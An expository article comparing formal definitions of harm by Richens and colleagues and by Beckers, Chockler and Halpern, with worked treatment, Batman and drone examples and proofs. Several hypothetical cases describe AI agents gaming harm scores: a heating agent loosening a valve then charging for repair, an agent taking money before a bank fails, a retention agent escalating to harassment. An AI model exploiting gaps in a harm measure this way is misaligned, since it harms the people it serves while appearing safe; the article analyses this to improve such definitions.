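# Gaming formal definitions of harm based on counterfactuals and causal models

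## What is a formal definition of harm, and what would an AI system do with one?

A formal definition of harm is a mathematical rule for deciding whether an action harmed someone and by how much. Philosophers have argued for decades about what harm is, mostly through counterexamples. In 2022 two groups of computer scientists proposed definitions that a machine could calculate, so that an AI system could keep harm low while pursuing another goal. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the system had acted in some standard way. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, ask whether the action caused an outcome that falls below an acceptable level of well-being.

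Suppose an AI agent manages the heating in a block of flats. One evening it loosens a valve in a tenant's boiler, but nothing leaks that night. In the morning the agent offers to tighten the valve for a fee, and the tenant pays. Suppose also that we measure harm one action at a time, comparing how the tenant fared just after each action with how she would have fared had the agent done nothing at that point. Loosening the valve made her no worse off that evening, and the repair saved her from a flood. By this measure the agent did no harm and some good, although the tenant paid for a working boiler that she already had the day before. The case is invented, but the measure is close to one that Richens and colleagues propose for sequences of decisions. The question throughout is how a definition can produce such a score, and whether a better one would avoid it.

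### One illness, two treatments

Richens and colleagues give a simple example involving a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors favour treatment 1. Richens and colleagues attribute this to the fact that treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

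To put that explanation into mathematics one needs a structural causal model: a set of variables, equations saying how each depends on others, and a probability distribution over the factors nobody observes. The equations below are a reconstruction that yields the paper's figures. Let $A$ be the treatment (0 for none, 1 or 2) and $Y$ the outcome (1 if the patient survives, 0 if she dies). Three hidden facts about the patient matter, and the model takes them to be independent:

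- $R = 1$ if she would recover unaided (probability 0.5)
- $E_1 = 1$ if treatment 1 works on her (probability 0.6)
- $E_2 = 1$ if treatment 2 cures her, and 0 if it kills her (probability 0.8)

With no treatment, $Y = R$. With treatment 1, $Y = 1$ if $E_1 = 1$, and otherwise $Y = R$. With treatment 2, $Y = E_2$.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we set $A = 1$ for everybody, the share who survive is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and if we set $A = 2$, it is also 0.8. A randomised trial measures these survival rates, so it cannot distinguish the two treatments.

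A counterfactual concerns a particular patient whose outcome we already know. If a patient died after treatment 2, we can infer that $E_2 = 0$, but we learn nothing about $R$, which still has an even chance of being 1. If we change $A$ to 0, keep everything else about her fixed and run the equations again, she survives with probability one half. One in five patients given treatment 2 die, so one in ten die who would have lived without it. For treatment 1 the same calculation gives zero, because anyone who died after it must have had $E_1 = 0$ and $R = 0$, and would have died untreated as well.

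That calculation also used a utility function and a baseline. The utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person (here, 1 for survival and 0 for death). The baseline is what we compare the actual outcome with to measure harm (here, no treatment).

The figure of one in ten depends on the independence assumption, which no trial can check because nobody can both take and not take the drug. If treatment 2 instead kills only patients who would have died anyway, its harm is zero. If it kills only patients who would have recovered, its harm is one in five. All three models predict the same trial results.

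### Why "do no harm" needs a comparison

The calculation follows philosophers' counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not done it. Hanna (2015) states the account in terms of possible worlds in *Harm*, comparing how the person fares in the actual world with how she fares in the closest world where the event does not occur.

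*A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg, describes a rival to the comparative account called the causal account, on which an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. This account requires a way to decide which states are bad, and Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to picking a level of well-being and calling everything below it bad. The account also fits poorly with some ordinary cases. A thief who takes half of your lottery winnings has harmed you, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state. The account still involves a comparison, because the standard formal tests for causation depend on what would have happened otherwise.

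Applying medicine's rule "first, do no harm" requires a comparison. A surgeon's incision leaves the patient worse off than she was a minute before but, if the operation succeeds, better off than she would have been without it. Even people who dislike counterfactuals make comparisons. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue for replacing the patient-by-patient comparison with average utilities, but they still judge a new treatment against the existing standard of care.

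Leaving the comparison out of an AI system's objective has odd effects, as Richens and colleagues show with the example of Alice, who invests 80 dollars in the stock market and expects a return of 100 dollars, give or take 100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by any factor from zero to twenty, make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and give back her 80 dollars. An assistant that maximises expected return scales the investment up twentyfold, which would turn a loss of 100 dollars into a loss of 2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the 10-dollar trade, and if its aversion to risk is strong enough it shrinks or cancels the investment, because variance doesn't separate the market's swings from the effects of the assistant's own actions. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her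 expected return.

### Bradley's doubt

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that trying to define harm was a mistake. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and said that better-behaved notions should replace it. According to de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, he considers the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible one available, but still fatally flawed. It implies that a man harms his friend by merely deciding not to give him a present (the omission problem), and that a fatal act does no harm if something else would have killed the victim a moment later (the pre-emption problem). Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, replies that the comparison shifts with context, as counterfactual statements generally do, and that with two further distinctions the account can survive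 these objections and others.

Beckers and colleagues give two reasons for designers of autonomous systems to try to define harm formally anyway. The first is that regulators already rely on the word. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the Commission recorded that stakeholders wanted a definition. The second is that autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. This reason now applies better to a dosing algorithm or a lane-keeping controller than to a current language model, which can discuss in ordinary words whether an act would hurt somebody. But anyone who wants to subtract harm from an objective function or prove theorems about it still needs a formula.

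The formulas move the disagreement to the choices made in applying them more than they refute Bradley. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model does not by itself determine whether someone was harmed; the modeller has to state the choices on which the answer depends. Richens and colleagues likewise leave the baseline to whoever applies their definition.

### What a measurement of harm takes as input

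Richens and colleagues list four inputs for measuring harm: a causal model, a utility function, a baseline and, where needed, a choice of causal paths. A system that acts more than once or affects more than one person also needs a time horizon and a rule for adding up harms, and the measurement can go wrong at any of these six inputs.

The causal model determines what would have happened otherwise, and the three models of treatment 2 show that the answer can differ widely even when the data are the same. The result also depends on whose model is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI system's own internal model, so a system with false beliefs about its effects can expect to do no harm and be badly wrong.

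The utility function determines what counts as a loss. Ours assigns 1 to survival and 0 to death, so a treatment that left every survivor in chronic pain would score the same as one that saved as many people and left none in pain.

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose a doctor withholds all treatment and the patient dies. The doctor did no harm relative to a baseline of no treatment, because the act and the baseline are the same. But if clinical guidelines called for treatment 1 and we use that as the baseline, the equations above give a 60% chance that the patient would have lived. A baseline need not be counterfactual. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which deals with damage that AI agents do to whoever deploys them, compares the owner's utility at the end with her utility at the start, and requires that an action by the agent contributed to the change. If we used that baseline for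 the tenant and measured the starting utility before the agent touched the valve, the fee would count as a loss.

Causal paths matter when an action affects a person in more than one way. Richens and colleagues imagine a badly designed trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. A measure of total harm or benefit counts every effect of the treatment, including the loss of that extra care. A path-specific measure can leave out the extra care and isolate the effect of the drug. Both measures are legitimate, and they can differ on whether the treatment is harmful or beneficial.

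The evaluation horizon is the time after which we stop counting consequences. In a made-up example from Sawant and Stensrud, one-sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die within a year, and the other five-sixths still carry a latent infection that may become active later. If we counted only deaths and stopped at twelve months, we would miss any deaths the infection caused later.

The last part of the definition is the rule for adding up harms. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a harm rate, the proportion of people an action leaves worse off than the alternative would have, from a harm value, the expected size of their losses. The rate counts a death the same as a headache. Sums over people can also hide how harm is distributed. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people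 in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a single poor minority. The totals are equal, but few people would call the policies equally acceptable. Sums over actions raise a similar difficulty, since the tenant's trouble with her boiler disappears when we score the evening and the morning separately.

### Three uses of a definition

A designer can build the number into the system's objective as a penalty. Richens and colleagues define a harm-penalized utility, $V = U - \lambda h$, where $U$ is the person's utility, $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty. Above that, the system accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least $1 + \lambda$ more units of expected benefit. In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the system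 prefers treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. But a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. If an improved treatment 2 cured 90% of patients and killed 10%, its harm would be 0.05, and the system would prefer it to treatment 1 whenever $\lambda$ was below 2.

The penalty can greatly reduce expected harm. Richens and colleagues applied it to a statistical model, fitted to trial data, of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. With a zero dose as the baseline, setting $\lambda$ to 100 moved the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day, and they could remove 90% of the expected harm by giving up 2% of the treatment's effect. This setting is about as favourable to the penalty as possible, because the algorithm chooses only a dose, and no dose can alter what would have happened to the patient at zero.

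The definition can also serve as a hard constraint that no amount of benefit can override. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no event, leaves the definition of harm open, and derives cautious upper bounds on its probability. A verifier can then check the bound for each proposed action against an acceptable level of risk. A limit of one in fifty would rule out both versions of treatment 2, however many patients they cured. However, the constraint does not penalize any risk of harm below the limit.

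The most ambitious use of a formal definition of harm is to prove that an AI system causes none. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, based on a model of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour and a verifier that checks the system against both. According to the paper, "cause no harm" could serve as the specification if harm and causation were formally defined. The guarantee would hold with respect to the world model and would cover only harm as the specification defines it.

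### Gaming, error and tampering

Gaming here means scoring well on a formal definition of harm while doing what people would judge to be harm, whether or not there is malice. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a customer-retention agent whose operator asks it to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. The paper classes this as a failure on the agent's side, a category that includes misread goals and over-optimised proxies, and separates it from cases in which the operator misconfigured the agent. The mechanism is the same when a harm score replaces the cancellation rate, because a system that searches through enough courses of action will find any that the score misjudges.

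Two other failures can look like gaming from outside. In honest error, the system's model is wrong, as when a drug has a side effect that nobody has recorded. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse system remains exposed to this. In tampering, the system corrupts the measurement itself, say by deleting the entry for the loosened valve from the maintenance log. One way to tell these failures from gaming is to imagine an auditor who restores every deleted record, corrects every false equation and then applies the same definition again. The score changes if the failure was honest error or tampering, but stays the same if it was gaming. In the boiler example, the auditor would know about the valve, the fee and the flood that never happened, but would still find no harm under a definition that scored each action separately against doing nothing.

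## How do the two leading definitions decide that an action did harm?

An auditor checking the boiler agent's record needs an exact rule for deciding whether an action did harm. Richens et al. and Beckers et al. each supply one. The two rules agree in many simple cases but can differ when the person would have fared just as badly whatever the agent did. A system penalized for harm has an incentive to look for those cases.

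### Counterfactual harm, term by term

Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ follows. In Definition 3 of their paper, Richens and colleagues set the harm equal to

$$h = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\}$$

where:

- $P$ is a probability calculated from the structural causal model.
- $x$ covers the facts that the action cannot affect, such as a patient's medical history.
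- $\bar a$ is the default action, whose outcome serves as the baseline.
- $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have followed from the default action, and $y^*$ runs over the values it could have taken.
- $U_{\text{actual}}$ is the utility of the person affected, given what happened, and $U_{\text{default}}$ is the utility she would have had if the default action had led to $y^*$. The agent may have other goals, and may not even know hers.

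As with the patient who died after treatment 2, we infer what we can about the hidden facts of the case and rerun the model with the default action, which gives a probability for each $y^*$. We multiply each probability by how much better off the person would have been with that $y^*$, then add up the results. With only a few possible outcomes, the integral is an ordinary sum.

If the person would have been worse off under the default action, the difference in utility is negative, and the maximum replaces it with zero. Without the maximum, possible outcomes in which the person would have been worse off could cancel those in which they would have been better off. Suppose a patient survives an operation with a disability that puts her utility at 0.5. Without the operation, she would have had an even chance of full health (utility 1) or death (utility 0). The average difference is zero, but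 the harm by Definition 3 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because she would have had a one-in-two chance of being better off by 0.5.

The benefit $b$ has the same formula with the two utilities swapped inside the maximum, so in this case it is also 0.25. Both numbers describe an action whose outcome is already known. Before choosing, an agent can calculate an action's expected harm and expected benefit by averaging these numbers over the action's possible outcomes.

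The expected harm of the default action is always zero, because its actual and counterfactual outcomes are the same. Richens and colleagues point out that this means only that no action is worse than itself, not that the default is a good action.

### The two treatments again

The maximum also makes expected harm depend on information that survival rates leave out. The table below uses the previous section's model of the two treatments and sorts patients by whether they would survive with and without each treatment.

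| Survives untreated? | Survives if treated? | Share of patients, treatment 1 | Share of patients, treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A trial gives the survival rates but not the number of patients in each row. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment, the expected benefit is the share of patients the treatment saves (0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2). The expected harm is the share it kills (0 and 0.1, respectively).

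If we subtract harm from benefit we get 0.3 for both treatments, which is also the difference between 80% survival and 50% survival. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that this holds in general. If we write $\mathbb{E}_a$ for an average over everything that might follow from action $a$ in the given circumstances, then

$$\mathbb{E}_a[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\bar a}[U]=\mathbb{E}_a[b]-\mathbb{E}_a[h]$$

The proof uses the fact that $\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,-z\}=z$ for any number $z$. Let $z$ be the difference between the person's actual utility and her utility under the default action. The first maximum is her benefit and the second is her harm. Averaging over all possible cases gives the theorem.

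Theorem 1 explains why an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm. Switching from treatment 1 to treatment 2 adds 0.1 to both the expected benefit and the expected harm, so expected utility does not change. The same would be true of a treatment that saved another 10% of patients and killed another 10%.

The harm-penalized utility, $V=U-\lambda h$, breaks the tie. If we use Theorem 1 to rewrite its expected value, we get

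$$\mathbb{E}_a[V]=\mathbb{E}_{\bar a}[U]+\mathbb{E}_a[b]-(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_a[h]$$

Expected utility already counts harm once, and the penalty counts it another $\lambda$ times, so the agent requires $1+\lambda$ units of benefit for each unit of harm. The results for the three options with $\lambda=1$ are below. The paper gives the survival rates and harms, and the other values are calculated from them.

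| Option | Expected utility | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Expected $V$ at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Treatment 1 ranks first, treatment 2 second, and no treatment last. Treatment 2 yields four units of benefit for each unit of harm, so it ranks above no treatment as long as $\lambda$ is below 3. An agent with a negative $\lambda$ would seek harm for its own sake.

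Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful while treatment 1 is available. If treatment 1 ran out, treatment 2 would still kill one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived, but it would no longer be strictly harmful, because the only alternative saves fewer people. An agent that maximises expected $V$ with any positive $\lambda$ never chooses a strictly harmful action (Theorem 2 of the paper).

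### Why outcomes alone are not enough

A designer might hope to avoid calculating counterfactuals by keeping an ordinary objective and having it penalize deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. The system would then choose treatment 1, as doctors do.

Richens and colleagues call such an objective factual because it assigns a score $J(a,x,y)$ to the action, circumstances and outcome that occurred. Expected utility and the rewards in standard reinforcement learning are factual. They also classify reward models that learn from human feedback as factual, even when the people giving the feedback try to penalise harmful actions.

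Their Theorem 4 shows that, for every factual objective $J$, the environment can change so that a policy that maximises $J$ is strictly harmful. The change affects only how actions lead to outcomes, and the result holds even if the system retrains from scratch in the new environment.

The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default. It also requires the person's utility to depend on outcomes to some degree, meaning that for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one must be better for her than the worst outcome of the other. The second condition fails for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

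A variation on the treatment example, which isn't in the paper but uses the same method, shows how the proof works. Suppose treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have recovered without it, and cures everyone else. Suppose treatment 2 also fails to cure 20% of patients, all of whom would have died anyway. The survival rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment, but the harm of treatment 1 has risen from 0 to 0.2, and that of treatment 2 has fallen from 0.1 to 0.

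The designer's objective depends only on actions and outcomes, whose statistics haven't changed. It therefore gives each treatment the same score as before, and the system keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now strictly harmful. Retraining doesn't help because the new data look just like the old data. An objective that favoured treatment 2 would be right in the new world but wrong in the old one. If an objective scored the treatments equally, a system that maximised it could choose the harmful treatment in either world.

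The general proof follows the same plan. Richens and colleagues first construct an environment in which the default and two other actions have equal expected utility. They then raise or lower the harm of one action by changing how its outcomes pair with the default's, without changing the outcome statistics of each action.

They also give a less contrived example, using their model of the drug aripiprazole. In the original model, patients' outcomes vary more at higher doses, so an objective that penalises variance selects lower doses, which happen to do less harm. Richens and colleagues then alter the model so that untreated patients' outcomes vary a great deal, and this extra variation shrinks as the dose rises. In the altered model, a variance penalty of any strength selects a dose with a lower expected improvement and a higher expected harm than the dose that simply maximises improvement.

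Theorem 4 is a strong argument for using counterfactuals if one accepts that the difference between the two worlds matters. Anyone who prefers to compare average utilities can reply that the same number of patients survive in both. The theorem also proves only that a harmful shift exists, not that a system is likely to encounter one.

The proof also creates a difficulty for harm-averse agents. An agent that calculates counterfactual harm cannot use data to distinguish two worlds that produce identical data, so it needs a causal model that draws on other evidence or assumptions. When no such model is available, Richens and colleagues suggest replacing harm with an upper bound on it. The share of patients whom a treatment kills cannot exceed the share who survive untreated or the share who die when treated. For both treatments, these shares are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.2. An agent using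 this bound would not underestimate harm, but it would again have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

### Actual causes

Beckers and colleagues begin with causation. The simplest test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test fails when a second event would otherwise have caused the same outcome, and philosophers of causation have long used such cases to argue that an event can cause an outcome that would have occurred anyway.

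Beckers and colleagues therefore adapt a definition of actual cause from Halpern, one of the three. They fix the values of all the unobserved factors, which they call the context, so that the equations determine everything that happens and no probabilities remain. Causes are also contrastive, meaning that we ask whether one event *rather than* another caused one result *rather than* another. Let $X$ be the variable or variables we suspect, with actual value $x$ and alternative value $x'$. Let $\varphi$ be what happened and $\varphi'$ a result incompatible with it. Then $X=x$ rather than $X=x'$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$ if three conditions hold:

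- **AC1.** $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables $W$ such that, if we change $X$ to $x'$ and hold $W$ at the values it in fact took, the model yields $\varphi'$.
- **AC3.** $X$ is minimal, so that no smaller part of it would meet the other conditions.

If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. But $W$ can be any set of variables in the model, and only one set has to work, so more causes pass AC2 than pass the but-for test. AC3 removes irrelevant details, so if striking a match caused a fire, striking it while wearing a hat is not a further cause.

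### From causes to harm

To get from causes to harm, Beckers and colleagues add three things to the causal model. The first is a variable $O$ for the person's outcome, which bundles together everything that affects how well off she is. They also add a utility $u$ for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a default utility $d$. An event $X=x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms the person if:

- **H1.** $u(o)<d$, so that she ends up below the default utility.
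- **H2.** For some alternative $x'$ and some better outcome $o'$, $X=x$ rather than $X=x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The event strictly harms her if, for the same alternative, a further condition holds:

- **H3.** $u(o)\le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that would have followed from $x'$ if we had held nothing else fixed.

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit her. Beckers and colleagues imagine a diner who considers leaving a tip but doesn't. The waiter would have been better off with the tip, so H2 holds. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, it is reasonable to set the default utility to that of a waiter who gets a tip. H1 then holds, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is the utility of a waiter without one, so there is no harm. Richens and colleagues reach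 the same two verdicts in similar cases by changing the default action.

H2 is needed because the default utility may be unattainable. When a disease has no lasting cure, even a successful operation can give the patient only temporary relief. If the default is good health, she is still below it afterwards. Without H2's requirement of a better outcome, we would have to say that the operation harmed her.

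H3 deals with a side effect of AC2. When we hold some variables fixed, we may imagine a situation that could not have come about, and the real alternative may have been worse than what happened. A self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a more serious collision harms its driver by H1 and H2, but it does not strictly harm him if the fence and the collision were its only options. Beckers and colleagues expect such cases to be rare because they require at least three possible outcomes, with the actual one better than the real alternative but worse than the imagined one.

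### A heart attack and a cannonball

The two definitions disagree about a case from Bradley that Beckers and colleagues analyse in detail. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Bradley's intuition is that the heart attack still harmed Batman, and Beckers and colleagues share it.

Their model has five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

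- $H$: Batman has a heart attack.
- $C$: a cannonball hits him.
- $S$: he dies of the heart attack, so $S=H$.
- $K$: the cannonball kills him, which happens if $C=1$ and $S=0$.
- $D$: he is dead, which happens if $S=1$ or $K=1$.

In the actual case, $H=1$ and $C=1$, so $S=1$, $K=0$ and $D=1$. Let his utility be 1 if he is alive and 0 if he is dead.

To apply Definition 3, we take the absence of a heart attack as the default. (Richens and colleagues write mainly about agents' actions but allow the definition to cover natural events.) If we set $H=0$, then $S=0$, so the cannonball kills him and $D=1$. His utility is 0 with or without the heart attack, so the harm is $\max\{0,\,0-0\}=0$.

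To apply the definition of Beckers and colleagues, we set the default utility at 1, the value of being alive. H1 holds because Batman's utility is 0. For H2, we hold $K$ at its actual value of 0, since the cannonball did not kill him. If we then set $H=0$, we get $S=0$ and $D=0$, and he lives. The heart attack is therefore an actual cause of his being dead rather than alive, and it harmed him. It also strictly harmed him, because H3 requires only that the alternative be no worse for him than what happened. Without the heart attack, and with nothing held fixed, the cannonball would have killed him, which is no worse.

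The calculation relies on a scenario that the model's equations rule out, in which a cannonball hits a living Batman without killing him. AC2 allows this scenario because it is used only to isolate what the heart attack contributed. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with their path-specific measure by leaving out the heart attack's effect on the cannonball's deadliness.

The verdict also depends on including $S$ and $K$ in the model. Suppose we kept only $H$, $C$ and $D$, with Batman dead if either $H=1$ or $C=1$. (Beckers and colleagues don't work through this version, but the result follows from their definition.) Both events happened, so if we hold either one at its actual value, Batman dies even without the other. Neither is therefore an actual cause on its own. Together they are a cause, because he would have lived if neither had happened, and AC3 allows the pair because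 neither event is a cause alone. The smaller model therefore implies that the heart attack and the cannonball together harmed Batman, although neither did so by itself.

Beckers and colleagues give a military example with the same structure. A drone must decide whether to bomb one of two neighboring camps. One holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp, killing the refugees. Beckers and colleagues think it plainly harmed them, but by Definition 3, with not bombing as the default, it did not, because they would have died anyway.

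The same difference could matter to a system looking for ways to make money that appear harmless. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 100 pounds from a customer's bank account the day before the bank fails and her savings are wiped out. She would have lost the money anyway, so Definition 3 gives a harm of zero against a default of leaving the account alone. The rival definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that this 100 pounds did not disappear in the bank's failure, because the agent had already taken it. With that fact fixed, she would have kept the money if the agent had left it alone, so the theft harmed her as long as the default utility is that of a customer who still has her money.

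Beckers and colleagues also show that, if we ignore the default utility and consider one alternative at a time, strict harm differs from a plain counterfactual comparison only when the alternative would have left the person's utility unchanged. The alternative could have led to the same outcome, as in Batman's case, or to a different outcome of equal value.

Their example is an agent who must choose which of two children will live. She wants both to live, but would be equally well off with either one surviving. Suppose she saves the first child. Saving the second instead would have left her no better off, so a counterfactual comparison finds no harm. But if we hold fixed that the first child lives and change her choice, both children live, so her choice strictly harmed her under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

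By symmetry, the other choice would have strictly harmed her too. A system forbidden to cause strict harm could not make either choice for her, even though neither is worse. Holding facts fixed helps identify harms that a plain comparison misses, but it can also count an action as harmful when no available action would have been better.

### What each definition leaves to judgement

Both definitions need a causal model and a utility function for the person affected. They differ in their other inputs and in what they produce:

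| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved factors | A probability for each possible case | One fixed case, with no probabilities |
| Alternatives | A single default action or policy | Every alternative in the model |
| Facts held fixed | Only those the action could not affect | Also any other variables, at their actual values |
| Threshold | None | The default utility |
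| Result | An amount of harm | Yes or no, for harm and for strict harm |
| Choices left to the modeller | The default action, whether to leave out any causal paths, and the weight $\lambda$ | The default utility, which alternatives to include, and whether harm or only strict harm matters |

When an action leads directly to a single outcome, the two definitions are closer than the table suggests. Richens and colleagues show how to recover the verdict of Beckers and colleagues from Definition 3 in a deterministic case. The action harmed a person if her utility is below $d$ and the largest harm found by trying each available action as the default is above zero. Using a single default can therefore change the verdict. A patient who dies after treatment 1 but would also have died untreated was not harmed under Definition 3 with no treatment as the default, but she was harmed under Beckers and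 colleagues' definition if treatment 2 would have cured her.

Searching through every alternative and every set of variables to hold fixed also takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether one event is an actual cause of another is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and deciding whether there was harm is at least as hard as that. Beckers and colleagues believe this won't matter for many applications, since policymakers can often work with a simplified model of a few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that even their model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody could check them all one by one. Definition 3 avoids the search because the modeller has already chosen the alternative.

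Neither paper offers a general rule for setting the default. Richens and colleagues compare the default action to the control group in a trial, which a researcher must choose to suit the question. Beckers and colleagues regard the default utility's flexibility as a strength. They think disagreements about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia can be traced to different defaults. They know of guidelines for choosing the variables in a causal model, but of no work on how to choose a default utility.

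Beckers and colleagues illustrate both choices with an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Betty is drowning in a river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, Veronica did no harm, because the alternative was worse. If we add a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the verdict depends on the default utility. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is being alive and uninjured, but not if it is drowning, which they think is a defensible choice given Betty's situation. Under Definition 3, the same disagreement would be about the default action. Veronica did no harm compared with leaving Betty in the river, but did some compared with a more careful rescue.

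## What does a proof that an agent avoids harm leave open?

Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that an agent that maximises harm-penalized utility never takes a strictly harmful action. The result holds for every utility function, environment and default action, as long as $\lambda$ is positive. It is much weaker than a proof that the agent is safe, though a designer could easily mistake it for one.

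### Theorem 2 and its proof

Suppose the agent chooses action $a$, and that $a$ is strictly harmful. Then there is another action $a'$ with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Since $\lambda$ is positive,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a'}[U]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}[h] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{a}[U]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}[h]$$

So $a'$ has the higher expected $V$, and an agent that maximises $V$ would not have chosen $a$. That is the whole proof. (The version in the paper's appendix has plus signs where it needs minus signs.)

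The proof uses no facts about $h$. If $h$ measured the litres of blue paint an action uses, the same argument would show that an agent penalised for blue paint never picks an action when another is at least as useful and uses less paint. Theorem 2 holds for any penalty subtracted in this way, so we need some other reason to believe that $h$ measures harm.

This matters most for actions that score zero. Measured harm is never negative, so no other action can score lower, and an action that scores zero can't be strictly harmful, whatever it does to people. When we scored the heating agent one action at a time, loosening the tenant's valve and the paid repair both scored zero, so Theorem 2 rules out neither.

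"Every default action" includes bad ones. Suppose the default in the two-treatment example is treatment 2 instead of no treatment. Richens and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it follows from their definition. Treatment 2 now has zero expected harm, as any default does. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have lived after treatment 2. One patient in five dies after treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of them, so the expected harm is 0.16. Treatment 1 is now strictly harmful, because both treatments still have an expected utility of 0.8. An agent that satisfies Theorem 2 therefore avoids treatment 1 and gives everybody treatment 2, including the 10% of patients who would have recovered untreated but die from the treatment. With no treatment as the default, the same theorem guarantees the opposite choice.

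Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent shares the user's goals, because $V$ contains the user's own utility. Suppose instead that the heating agent maximises the landlord's savings minus $\lambda h$, with $\lambda=2$. Compared with leaving the heating alone, turning it down saves the landlord 5 pounds and lowers the tenant's utility by 1, which is a harm of 1. The score is 5 − 2 = 3, so the agent turns the heating down. Leaving it alone would have given the tenant more utility and done less harm, so turning it down was strictly harmful even by the agent's own measure of harm.

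### Why a search is a harder test than a counterexample

Philosophers test definitions of harm with counterexamples, many of them far-fetched, such as a person who is hit by a cannonball just after a fatal heart attack. A judge whose definition failed only in such cases might never make a mistake, because which cases come to court has little to do with the flaws in the definition. But if an agent searches for the plan with the best score, and the plans that the definition misjudges tend to score well, a long enough search will find one, however rare they are.

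Some made-up numbers show how quickly this happens. Suppose one plan in 1,000 harms somebody in a way that the definition misses, so a judge who sees plans at random makes one mistake per 1,000. An agent considers $n$ random plans and takes the one with the highest profit after the harm penalty. Harmless plans earn up to 100 pounds. The misjudged plans earn 120, because they take something from somebody, and they incur no penalty. The penalty is large enough to rule out all other harmful plans. The agent then picks a misjudged plan whenever it comes across at least one, which has probability $1-0.999^n$:

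| Plans considered | Chance that the agent picks a misjudged plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The definition is right about 99.9% of plans in every row.

The result depends on the misjudged plans earning more than the others. If their profits followed the same distribution as the other plans', the winner would be a misjudged plan one time in 1,000, however long the search. But where harming people is profitable, we should expect the misjudged plans to earn more. The penalty removes the profitable harmful plans that the definition recognises, and the harmless plans have to make money without taking it from anyone, so only the misjudged plans can still profit from harm.

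A heavier penalty doesn't help and can make things worse. Suppose we add a plan that earns 125 pounds and has a small side effect, which the definition correctly scores as a harm of 1. At $\lambda=2$ this plan scores 123 and beats the misjudged plans. At $\lambda=10$ it scores 115, so the agent switches to a misjudged plan that scores 120.

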